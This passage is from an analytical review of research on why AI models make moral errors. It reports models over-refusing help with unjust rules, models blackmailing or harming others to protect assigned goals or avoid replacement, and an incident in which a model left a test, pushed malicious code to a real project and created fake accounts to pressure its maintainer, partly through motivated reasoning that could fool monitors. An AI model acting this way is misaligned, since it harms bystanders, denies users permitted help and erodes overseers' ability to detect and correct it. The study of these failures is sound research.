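| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning helped the GPT-5.4 models most and made GLM-4.5 worse. GPT-5.4 mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions, so size did not reliably predict performance. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that coherent values emerge with scale.

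The paper's measure fails a sequence for even a tiny dip. Most failures do seem to have been small, since a curve that moved in only one direction accounted for 93% of the variation on average. But the measure passes flat sequences, so a model that rejected every step of a ladder would score perfectly without responding to the improvements. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose average win rates hardly changed from step to step. With reasoning on, it showed a statistically clear trend in only 58% of sequences, compared with 86% for GPT-5.4 nano with reasoning off. The paper also reports that models were least coherent about religion and personal freedom, and suggests that the training text contains real disagreement on these subjects. The sample is too small to support this, with one ladder on religion and three on personal freedom.

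The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Suppose a model prefers a shallow recession to a deeper one, the deeper one to some unrelated outcome, and that outcome to the shallow recession. Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles of this kind, but this one includes two nearly identical options, and three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 will seldom include such a pair. Models may therefore rank very different outcomes consistently and still be erratic about similar ones. People are probably somewhat erratic about close choices too, but without human scores on the ladders, nobody can say how unusual the models are.

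A rough ordering would be enough for the home-care assistant when the danger is 0.9, far above the point at which its decision should change. Nearer that point, an erratic assistant might call a nurse when the danger is 0.45 but respect the refusal when it is 0.5. No pair of weights produces both decisions. If respecting the refusal is wrong, it is hard to call that a priority error, because the assistant has not applied any ordering consistently enough to blame the ordering.

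### Shifts that a fact justifies and shifts that nothing justifies

A change of verdict is a sign of instability only if nothing relevant has changed. In Sauter and Schirmer's study, the changes of context that made models more likely to break moral rules included turning strangers into family and describing suffering vividly. Turning strangers into family adds a fact that may be relevant, but describing suffering vividly adds very little.

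On the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule, but a model that broke it in 10% of cases shifted about as far, on average, as one that broke it in half of them. Following the rule in plain cases therefore does not ensure that a model will resist a moving description. However, Sauter and Schirmer included no morally irrelevant changes for comparison. Since Shaw and colleagues found that unrelated stories can also alter choices, part of the shift may come from adding any text at all.

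Van Nuenen and Sachdeva included such changes in their study of Reddit posts about blame, along with others that could count as evidence. In some versions the narrator added that most people they had talked to thought they had overreacted, which raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator by 4.3 points. Other people's opinions are weak evidence about who was at fault, so a small shift is reasonable. In other versions the narrator wrote, "I don't think I did anything wrong here," which raised that share by 1.9 points. In one post, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because it made her anxious. When he added that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

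| Change | Effect | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial detail added, removed or altered | 7.5% of verdicts changed, about the same as on repetition | Nothing |
| Same instructions moved to a different part of the prompt | 22.5% changed | Nothing |
| Model asked to explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% changed | Perhaps better reasoning, but no new fact |
| Story retold from another point of view | 24.3% changed | Perhaps doubts about a narrator's honesty |
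| Narrator adds self-criticism, self-defence or other people's views | 10.8% changed | Weak evidence about what happened |
| Suffering described vividly | Usually 5–15 points towards breaking the rule | Very little |
| Strangers become family | Usually 5–15 points towards breaking the rule | A new fact whose weight people dispute |

The second row shows the clearest failure. Moving identical instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers usually put them, adds no information about the dispute, but it changed more than a fifth of the verdicts, compared with about 8% when the researchers repeated a question unchanged. Models built to reason at length did little better, changing 19.4% of their verdicts across different formats.

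When the researchers supplied only the post and no instructions, the verdict differed from the usual one 55% of the time. The share of answers that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% gave no verdict at all. The 55% is approximate because a language model had to infer the verdicts from free-form advice, and two people doing the same task agreed on the exact category only 66% of the time. It also combines changes in judgement with changes in tone, since an answer can offer sympathy without implying a different view of who was wrong. But people who consult a chatbot usually just describe their problem, so they will mostly get the sympathetic answer, whatever verdict the model would have given if asked to judge.

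The verdicts were unstable mainly in close cases. Changes to the text altered a model's verdict 54% of the time when it had originally blamed nobody, compared with 8.9% when it had blamed the other person. The ladders also suggested that models are reliable about large differences and erratic about small ones. An agent with a fairly steady ordering of values and a little noise would behave this way. The noise matters most in the decisions people find hardest, which are also the ones they are most likely to want advice about.

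### Refusing to help with bad rules

One habit is consistent enough to look like a true priority error. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) studied what models do when someone asks for help getting round a rule that does not deserve obedience, such as a journalist evading an authoritarian government's censors or a tenant getting round a housing policy that discriminates against families. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,290 cases. In most of them, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone had applied it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. The rest were controls, in which the rule was fair and a model ought to refuse. A language model filtered out any case in which a reasonable person could defend the bad rule.

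The researchers collected answers from 18 model versions in seven families. They counted any answer without usable advice as a refusal, even if it was sympathetic and suggested a lawyer. The models refused in 75.4% of the cases with bad rules and helped in the other 24.6%. They helped in 4.2% of the control cases, so they distinguished good rules from bad ones to some extent. More than half of the cases with bad rules called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a security system. In the remaining cases with bad rules, the models still refused 59.6% of the time.

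Models differed widely. The GPT-5.4 versions helped with only 7.7% to 10.8% of requests about bad rules, and reasoning made no difference. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of these requests, but also with 33.5% of requests to evade fair rules. The gap between its two rates was slightly larger than average, so it did distinguish bad rules from fair ones, but it helped people evade fair rules too often. Whether a rule was legitimate affected Claude's and Gemini's responses the most. No model helped often with requests about bad rules and rarely with requests about fair ones.

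Refusals like these could come from ranking compliance too high or from failing to see that the rule lacks authority. The cases stated the relevant facts, so a model that failed to see this had overlooked information it was given. Pattison and colleagues checked whether the models considered the rule's defect in their answers, and found that they did in 56.5% of the refusals. The researchers conclude that models can reason about legitimacy but this reasoning does not govern what they do.

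Their figures support the second half of that conclusion more strongly than they point out. Combined, the figures show that models helped in about 26% of the cases where they considered the defect and about 23% of the cases where they did not. If failing to see the defect were the main obstacle, seeing it should have made a much bigger difference. But these totals pool all the models, and a permissive model that helps without discussing the rule could hide a stronger link in the others.

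An answer counted as considering a defect in the rule if it treated the rule's authority as an open question, even if it then decided in the rule's favour and so did not recognise the defect. The language model that marked the answers also found such discussion more often than human reviewers did, so the true share is probably below 56.5%. Some refusals may have had a separate justification. The marking model found that about 70% of the answers without usable advice mentioned some harm apart from breaking the rule, such as legal trouble for the user, though the researchers think this figure is too high. A chatbot also has only the user's word that the landlord or the government is behaving badly, so a model that doubts the story may be missing a fact it cannot check.

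The refusals that ignored the defect are also ambiguous. They look like failures of moral sensitivity, but a model that ranks compliance above every other value could ignore the defect too, because it has no reason to examine the rule.

Lazar suggests a cause that fits neither description neatly. He thinks that training models to obey their own rules also leads them to enforce other people's rules on users. Such a model would be misapplying a priority that is reasonable for its own conduct to the conduct of others. He also describes asking models to help him find internet posts by people who wanted to get around unjust rules. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, flatly refused. Claude hesitated and explained its concerns, then helped once he had answered them. One researcher's experience is weak evidence, but it suggests that reluctance to help can come from a fixed priority in one model and a lack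 of reassurance in another.

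## How to tell which source caused a given error

The obvious test is to supply what the model seems to lack and see whether its decision changes. Lazar did this informally when he answered Claude's concerns about helping people get round unjust rules, and Claude's decision changed.

The full test applies two corrections separately. An investigator first gives the agent the missing fact, changes nothing else, and checks whether it now decides correctly. She then restores the original situation, corrects only the agent's ordering of values, and checks again. The error came from missing information if only the added fact fixes the decision, and from wrongly ordered values if only the corrected ordering does. If the agent still goes wrong with both corrections in place, it has some other fault, such as misapplying a norm.

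### Running the test on a language model

To test the home-care assistant, the investigator would restore the records and messages it had on the evening of the refusal, add the hospital's warning about the missed dose, and run it again. She would need many runs, because a model's decisions vary between runs, and a comparison case, because any added text can change a model's choice. Suppose the assistant respects the refusal in 90 of 100 runs with nothing added, 80 with an irrelevant sentence about the hospital's car park, and 15 with the warning instead. Only the 65-point difference between the last two figures is evidence that the content of the warning mattered.

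She also has to check that the assistant believed the warning. If it dismissed the warning as an automated notice, its failure to change course would reveal little about its values. She can ask it how dangerous the missed dose is, though its answer may not match the belief it acts on.

Correcting the ordering is harder because a language model has no autonomy weight that the investigator can set to 0.3. The investigator can add an instruction to give more weight to the client's health, but the assistant might take this as a hint that her health is in danger. One check is to repeat the instruction in a case where the assistant knows that the missed dose is almost certainly harmless. With the correct weights, it should still respect the refusal. If it calls a nurse anyway, the instruction has either overcorrected the ranking or implied a danger that doesn't exist.

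### Errors that either repair fixes, and errors that need both

In the decision model, the investigator can make both corrections exactly, but the test can still fail to identify a single cause. The table shows four assistants that all wrongly respect the refusal. As before, the correct probability of danger is 0.9 and the correct autonomy weight is 0.3.

| Estimate of danger | Autonomy weight | Only the estimate corrected | Only the weight corrected | Both corrected |
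|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | Call a nurse | Respect the refusal | Call a nurse |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | Respect the refusal | Call a nurse | Call a nurse |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | Respect the refusal | Respect the refusal | Call a nurse |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | Call a nurse | Call a nurse | Call a nurse |

The first two assistants have one fault each, and the test identifies it. The third has both faults in full, so correcting only its facts or only its values does not fix the error. An investigator who tried the two repairs separately might wrongly conclude that neither facts nor values contributed to the error.

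The fourth assistant also has both faults, but they are milder, and it makes the wrong decision only because it has both. It respects the refusal because its autonomy weight of 0.35 is slightly more than its wellbeing weight times its estimate of the danger, 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325. Raising the estimate to 0.9 increases that product to 0.585, and the assistant calls a nurse. Lowering the autonomy weight to 0.30 instead raises the wellbeing weight to 0.70 and the product to 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the assistant again calls a nurse.

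The fourth assistant made an information error under our definitions, because the first step is to check what the agent would have done with the facts. Someone who checked the ordering of its values first could just as reasonably call it a priority error. A critic who accepts any autonomy weight from 0.2 to 0.4 has a better reason to blame the estimate, because 0.35 is within that range.

These mixed cases complicate any count of errors by source. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, of which 30 can be fixed only with the missing facts, 30 only with a better ordering of values, 30 with either one, and 10 only with both. If developers supply the facts first, they fix 60 errors, and correcting the ordering then fixes the other 40. If they correct the ordering first, the numbers are reversed, so whichever source they address first looks like the main one. Developers can still find out which repair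 would prevent more errors in the current system, but there may be no single answer to which source is the main one.

### One conflict in eight forms

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, ran something close to the first half of the test. They kept a conflict of values the same and varied how they presented it, including how much the model had to find out for itself. In each conflict, the model could preserve its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. In earlier safety tests that put models in this position, some blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced.

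The researchers paired 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts, which they presented in eight forms. The last six forms used only 94 of the conflicts.

| Form | What the model does | Rate of harmful choices or actions |
|---|---|---|
| Bare choice | Picks one of two options | Near 0% or 100% for most conflicts |
| Choice, then action | Picks an option, then uses a tool | Near 0% or 100% for most conflicts |
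| Story, fixed options | Reads a fictional scenario and picks an option | 37.5% |
| Story, free answer | Describes its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Story, tool | Chooses one of five tools | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, harm stated | Acts after reading open messages and a statement that only the harmful action will save the goal | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, harm unstated | Reads the same messages and works out which action would save the goal | 25.4% |
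| Mailbox, nothing open | Finds the messages first, then works out the rest | 2.8% |

In the bare choice, the model answers with a single token, such as the letter A or B, so the researchers could read the probability of each answer directly instead of sampling many replies. They wanted to know whether two numbers, the importance of the goal and the severity of the harm, could explain these probabilities.

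To get those numbers, they asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose, and separately which of two harms was more severe. They fitted a Bradley–Terry scale to each set of comparisons. The scales predicted the direction of 99% of the goal comparisons and 98% of the harm comparisons. The model had never compared a goal with a harm at this stage. The researchers then tested this rule:

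log-odds of choosing harm ≈ *a* + *b* × importance of goal − *c* × severity of harm

Because the rule is additive, a more important goal raises the log-odds of harm by the same amount, whatever the harm is. The same increase in log-odds can change the probability by very different amounts. Adding 2 to the log-odds would raise a 50% chance of harm to 88%, but a 2% chance only to about 13%.

The rule explained 55.8% of the variation in conflicts not used to fit it. Importance alone explained 23.4%, and severity alone 30.2%. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the harm it was paired with raised the total only to 59.2%, so the model seems to weigh importance against severity in a fairly simple way.

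However, the additive rule explained 81.0% when the researchers estimated the effect of each goal and harm from the conflicts instead of from the two scales. The model's judgement of how bad a harm is compared with other harms was therefore an imperfect guide to how much that harm counted against a goal. An investigator who relies on such comparisons to find a bad ordering could blame the wrong value.

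### What a low rate of harm can hide

The mailbox results look reassuring at first, because the more the model had to discover, the less harm it did. To find out why, Jaipersaud and Creager split the harmful-action rate into two parts:

harmful-action rate = share of runs that reach a resolution × share of those resolutions that are harmful

A model resolves the conflict in a run if it either takes the harmful action or refuses it and gives up the goal. Suppose two models each act harmfully in 10% of runs. The first resolves the conflict in 20% of its runs and chooses harm in half of those. The second resolves it in every run and chooses harm in 10% of them. Better search skills could greatly raise the first model's rate of harm, perhaps to nearly 50%. They would not affect the second model in this way, because it already resolves the conflict every time.

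When the model had to find the messages itself, 84% of runs reached no resolution. About 13% of runs ended in refusal and 2.8% in harm, so roughly one in six resolved runs was harmful. In most of the runs that avoided harm, the model never got as far as choosing.

For this model, missing information often prevented harm. Its rate of harmful action rose from 25.4% to 45.3% of runs when it had the facts and a plain statement that only the harmful action would save its goal. The added facts gave an agent with poorly ordered values the means to act on them, whereas the information view predicts that more facts will usually lead to better decisions. The statement may also have nudged the model toward the harmful action, so better information may not account for all of the rise.

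With the facts of the conflict unchanged, the model's rate of harm rose from 47.8% to 73.8% when it chose a tool instead of describing its next action. The share of runs that reached a resolution fell slightly, from 91.7% to 86.9%, but the harmful share of those resolutions rose from 52.1% to 84.9%. Asking a model what it would do may therefore underestimate how often it causes harm when it uses tools.

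The split doesn't separate information errors neatly from priority errors. In some runs without a resolution, the model found a safe alternative or passed the problem to someone else, which may have been the best decision available. The labels are also approximate, because a language model assigned them and a researcher who checked 30 of the runs with nothing open agreed on 25. Jaipersaud and Creager tested only one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is far less capable than current agents. A stronger model would probably leave fewer mailboxes unsearched.

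### An agent that attacked a stranger's project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had to diagnose a real error in 2026. In July it was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and switched off some safeguards. In the most serious case, the model left the exercise, submitted malicious code to a real software project run by someone unconnected to the test, and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

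During a safety test, a model called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. At first nobody could tell what kind of error this was. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted AISI as unsure how far the model believed the scenario was fictional. If it did believe this, and would have stopped had it known the scenario was real, it made an information error.

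In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident for AISI without internet access. Agents on long tasks periodically replace the full record of their work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from the point where the model was about to submit the code, reworded the misleading parts, and added up to 16 clarifications. These said or suggested that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers then either let the model continue its task or asked it about the situation.

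With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the scope of its task, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparation of a harmful action as continuing. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

In Anthropic's own replays, the timing of the warning mattered a great deal. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that a warning about harm to real people, placed in the model's notes beforehand, cut the share of runs in which the model started an attack from 83% to 13%. Once an attack was under way, the model abandoned it on its own in 2% of runs, and explicit evidence that the developers were real raised this only to 5%. Anthropic called this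 "momentum", because the model's own progress notes seemed to confirm that its plan was acceptable.

The two sets of replays differ on the first half of the test, but they are compatible because AISI's began after the model had committed itself to the plan. The decision to start the attack looks mostly like an information error, judging by the early warning, but the decision to continue does not, judging by the later ones. An investigator therefore has to specify which decision she is diagnosing and supply the missing fact before the agent makes it.

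### Three readings of the replay

Mythos 5 may have had a bad acted ordering that put finishing the task above the interests of strangers. If it also ranked obedience above the task, this would explain why 16 clarifications had no effect while a direct prohibition nearly always worked. AISI's larger evaluation, with 100 simulated scenarios, also supports this interpretation. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and when it did not, the main reason in its written reasoning was usually a practical obstacle.

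In the same evaluation, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 ever attempted to deliver an attack, but their reasons differed. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 may therefore attempt attacks if they become easier. Opus 5.5's record is also hard to interpret, because the newer Anthropic models often suspected that someone was testing their values.

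Wrongly ordered values alone don't explain the effect of Anthropic's early warning. An agent that gave strangers almost no weight should have started the attack anyway, unless it read the warning as an implicit order. Mythos 5 also argued at length that the maintainer was simulated, which such an agent would have had no need to do.

Those arguments support a second reading, that the model received the information but did not believe it. Some suspicion was reasonable, because cybersecurity tests often use simulated people and networks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems after being wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access. AISI's replays were simulations, so a model that doubted that they were real would have been right. Järviniemi and colleagues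 do not think that this undermines their main findings about Mythos 5.

But the model's reasons for doubt were poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the testers because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. It also treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, though it was running in 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers questioned the model after each step, and it called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on.

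Honest mistakes would probably have been in both directions, so Järviniemi and colleagues suspect *motivated reasoning*, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish its task acceptably. On this account, the model really holds the false belief, but it does so because of its priorities. Giving the model the fact again would help little, because the model would find a new reason to reject it. They suggest that training may have rewarded such reasoning when it led to completed tasks, but they had no access to the details of that training.

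The remaining explanation is a gap between judging and acting. Given the same summary, Mythos 5 condemned the attack when asked about it but continued it when left to work. Perhaps its safety training shaped its answers to questions more than its conduct on long, difficult tasks. Podschwadek's robot MU14 could have the same fault. Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also attacked frequently in situations where they said attacking would harm a real person. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and at most a slight one in the others.

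Part of this gap may be a failure of moral sensitivity. Asking a model "would this harm a real person?" directs its attention to harm, but nothing in the task does. Only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A model could accept that the maintainer was real without connecting this to its own actions.

Jaipersaud and Creager found almost no gap in their second form, in which Qwen2.5 first picked an option and then chose a tool. The researchers inserted each answer in turn, regardless of what the model would have picked. Qwen2.5 took the harmful action 98.1% of the time after the harmful answer and 3.4% of the time after the refusal. But its answer was still in the conversation when it acted, only one step later. Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 in a separate branch, so its verdict was never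 in its context when it acted. A useful experiment would be to copy the answer "this would harm a real person" into Mythos 5's notes and let it continue. If it stopped, the problem was probably that it had not considered the harm. If it argued that the answer was mistaken, that would favour motivated reasoning. If it accepted the answer and attacked anyway, the fault would lie in the ordering of values it acts on.

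The evidence so far best fits motivated reasoning, combined in many runs with a failure to consider harm. This makes the error mainly one of priorities, although it often looked like a mistake of fact. Motivated reasoning also makes such errors harder to catch. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's other incidents, an automated monitor would probably have missed the model's behaviour because the model's bad reasoning made it appear justified. All these interpretations rely on the model's answers and written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced its actions.

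Models also differ in how prone they are to this fault. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

### Tracing an incident back to its causes

Accident investigators in aviation seldom look for a single cause. They trace a chain that runs from a pilot's slip back through supervision and the habits of the airline. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this approach and sort causes into three groups:

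- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data, the feedback it received, its standing instructions, and the code that connects it to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the situation, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or information that the agent could not reach.
- **Cognitive errors** are the agent's own failures in observing, understanding, deciding or acting.

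Contextual and system factors help to produce cognitive errors, which come last in the chain. In the home-care case, a letter that the hospital never sent is a contextual factor. Overlooking a letter that arrived is an error of observation, and giving autonomy too much weight is an error of decision. A system factor may have caused the error of decision. Ezell and colleagues point out that feedback can teach a model to trade off objectives badly, and give the example of a model that learned to refuse harmful requests and now refuses too much.

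The scheme also covers causes of the July incident that the three readings leave out. Cyber Daily, a news site, reports that AISI had configured the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more creative and transgressive attempts. AISI had also not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because it did not think models with safety training needed the instruction. Both are contextual factors, and AISI might have prevented the attack by correcting either one beforehand.

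But the scheme doesn't settle whether Mythos 5 disbelieved the evidence, which would be an error of understanding, or ranked its task too high, which would be an error of decision. An investigator still needs replays to tell which happened, and replays require records. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used. They also want investigators to see the agent's written reasoning, though they cite research in which models learned to hide undesirable behaviour after training that penalised reasoning about it.

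### Contesting a decision

People affected by a machine's decision also need to tell which kind of error it made, but they usually can't rerun it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives them two rights that roughly match the distinction between facts and priorities. Article 16 lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected and incomplete data completed. Article 22 lets them contest certain significant decisions that were fully automated and ask for a human to intervene.

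A complaint is easier to answer if it identifies the fault precisely. Suppose the home-care assistant calls a nurse against a client's wishes, and the client objects.

| Her objection | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| A fact in my record is wrong or missing | The record, and a rerun with the correction |
| The assistant ignored something it had been told | Logs of what it read, and a rerun that draws attention to the fact |
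| It gave my wishes too little weight | Its decisions in many similar cases |
| It misunderstood what my wellbeing requires | Its instructions, and a rerun that spells out the meaning |

The client can prove the first objection most easily, because she may have the correct prescription in her hand. The third is the hardest to prove, because she sees only her own case and the company holds the records of other cases. Complaints will therefore tend to reveal factual errors even when the ordering of values is equally at fault. If an assistant makes both mistakes mildly, correcting the record may be enough to reverse its decision. The client would then have no reason to complain further, and the assistant would keep applying the same faulty ordering to everyone else in its care.

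## Ways to reduce each kind of error

Correcting a model's information doesn't fix wrongly ordered values, so developers need separate remedies for the two kinds of error. To reduce information errors, they can train a model to notice what it doesn't know and find it out before acting. To reduce priority errors, they can correct the model's choices case by case, give it a written ranking of values, or change its priorities by modifying its internals.

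### Asking the question that could change the verdict

In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained an early system to ask questions about moral situations. It works alongside Delphi, a model that judges short descriptions of actions as bad, OK or good. Offering someone a cup of coffee is normally fine, but offering one to a toddler is irresponsible, so "Who did you offer it to?" is a better question than "When did you offer it?"

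To teach the system this difference, the researchers rewarded questions whose possible answers would lead to very different verdicts. For each question, another model imagined one answer that would strengthen the original verdict and one that would weaken it. Delphi then judged the situation again with each answer added, giving a probability for each of its three verdicts. The reward was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, *P* and *Q*:

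JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

*M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and each sum runs over the three verdicts. Suppose the answer "a colleague" gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for bad, OK and good, and "a toddler" gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Asking who received the coffee then earns a reward of about 0.45. If "in the morning" gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and "in the afternoon" gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, asking about the time of day earns only about 0.01.

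For 44% of ClarifyDelphi's questions, human annotators could think of one answer that would support their own judgement and another that would reverse it. The figure was 34% for a question-writer without this training and 37% for a system that always asked why. Another system wrote a range of questions for each situation and picked the one with the highest divergence. Answers to its questions reversed Delphi's verdict more often than answers to ClarifyDelphi's (33% against 25%), but annotators could think of both kinds of answer for only 35% of its questions. So a question that changes Delphi's verdict is not always one that people think could change their own. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi is inconsistent and has limited cultural awareness, and that most of the people who supplied the training data lived in the United States.

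ClarifyDelphi's reward also ignores how likely each answer is, which affects the value of information. Phoning the pharmacy was worth 0.04 when the home-care assistant put the probability of danger at 0.1, and 0.12 when it put the probability at 0.3. The reward would be the same in both cases because it depends only on how far apart the two verdicts would be. It also includes no penalty for asking, so the system always produces a question.

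### Learning when to ask

Newer methods also train a model to decide whether a question is worth asking. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents one called CIGAsk, developed for factual queries that leave something out, such as a request for a company's loss when the accounts list one for 2018 and another for 2019.

CIGAsk adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct answer. The first measures how much the user's reply helped:

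gain = log P(right answer, with the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)

The first reward is based on how much the reply raises the log probability of the right answer under a fixed reference model. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. The second reward teaches the model when to ask. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous query, and loses 0.3 for answering one without asking or for asking about a clear query.

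The researchers tested CIGAsk on 1,952 queries about financial tables, with GPT-4o playing the user. The table compares it with other ways of using the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy is an F1 score for the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Method | Accuracy | Asked when the query was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
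| Always asks first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Instructions let it choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Trained on example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Instructions alone did not get the model to ask clarifying questions at the right times. When asking was optional, it asked more often about clear queries than ambiguous ones, and requiring it to ask every time made its answers worse.

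Even CIGAsk asks many needless questions. About 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 queries, CIGAsk would ask questions on roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about three in five of its questions would be unnecessary. A home-care assistant with this record would notice most gaps in its information, but its client might soon stop answering its questions.

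Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, tried to reduce this burden in software engineering. When they removed details from bug reports, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then trained a small model, CLARITI, to question a simulated user before the agent started work, rewarding questions that were relevant to the task and that a user could realistically answer. With CLARITI's help, the agent solved 36.8% of incomplete reports, about as many as with GPT-5's help, but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per report and GPT-5 asked 5.1. They found that extra questions often failed to improve results or made them worse, because irrelevant answers cluttered the agent's instructions.

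In the home-care case too, the assistant should consider whether the client can answer a question before asking her. She can say whether anyone from the hospital has phoned her, but she probably doesn't know whether missing a dose is dangerous, so the assistant should ask the pharmacist about that.

Asking also takes time, though good questions can save some of it later. *SpeakRL* (2025) reports that training a model to ask for missing details raised its success rate by 80% and shortened its conversations. But conversation length is a poor measure of delay when someone may be in danger. An assistant with only one question for the pharmacy may still wait on hold while the client goes without her medicine.

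Questions can also intrude on privacy, and neither CIGAsk's rewards nor CLARITI's penalize this. Phoning the pharmacy may reveal that the client is refusing treatment, which she might not want anyone to know. If revealing this does 0.05 of harm on the decision model's scale, a call worth 0.04 is not justified. How many questions an agent should ask therefore depends partly on how it ranks privacy against its other values.

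These newer results come from tasks with known right answers, and CIGAsk's training also needs labels showing which queries are ambiguous. To train a moral agent this way, developers would first have to decide which verdicts are right, and that requires an ordering of values.

### Learning an order of reasons from corrections

One way to give an agent an ordering is to correct its decisions and tell it why they were wrong. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, describe a simulated robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot moves onto a part of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person in. Suppose one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge, blocking the way to the rescue. The robot learns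 as follows:

1. It registers two morally relevant facts, that someone is on the bridge and that someone is drowning.
2. It applies the rules it has learned so far. The person on the bridge is a reason to wait, and the drowning person is a reason to attempt a rescue.
3. It checks whether any next move is compatible with both rules. None is, because the rescue requires it to move onto the bridge at once.
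4. It has not yet learned which reason takes priority, so it picks one at random. Suppose it picks waiting. A filter then blocks the move onto the bridge, and the robot stays where it is.
5. A moral judge, who can be a human observer or a program, tells the robot that it should have attempted the rescue because someone was drowning.
6. The robot ranks that reason above the one it acted on, and in similar situations it will now attempt the rescue.

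If the robot had not known that a drowning person was a reason to act, the same correction would have added that rule. The method can therefore teach an agent both which facts matter and how to rank them. Anyone can also read the resulting rules and object to them.

MedEthEx was a forerunner, but it learned from verdicts without reasons. Anderson and colleagues gave it cases with the correct action marked, and it searched for conditions that fitted all of them. One condition was that an action is better if it scores at least 1 point higher on avoiding harm and no more than 2 points lower on autonomy. The program applies such conditions to new cases and revises them when a counterexample appears. It can learn only from cases on which ethicists agree, whereas the robot needs only one judge, whose opinion may be controversial.

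The ordering in the bridge example is controversial because it requires the robot to push one person into dangerous water to reach another. It is also strict, so the rescue takes priority even when it is unlikely to succeed and the person on the bridge is likely to drown. An assistant that ranked danger above refusal in this way would call a nurse over the slightest risk, unless someone specified how likely a danger must be to count.

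Baum and colleagues left testing to later work. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a first version with an automated judge. In early experiments, the agent learned reasons from corrections and acted on those reasons. Dargasz also discusses how the method neglects consequences and their probabilities. A simulated bridge has very few morally relevant facts, and the program labels them for the robot, whereas a home-care assistant would have to find them in a pile of letters.

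### Writing the ordering down

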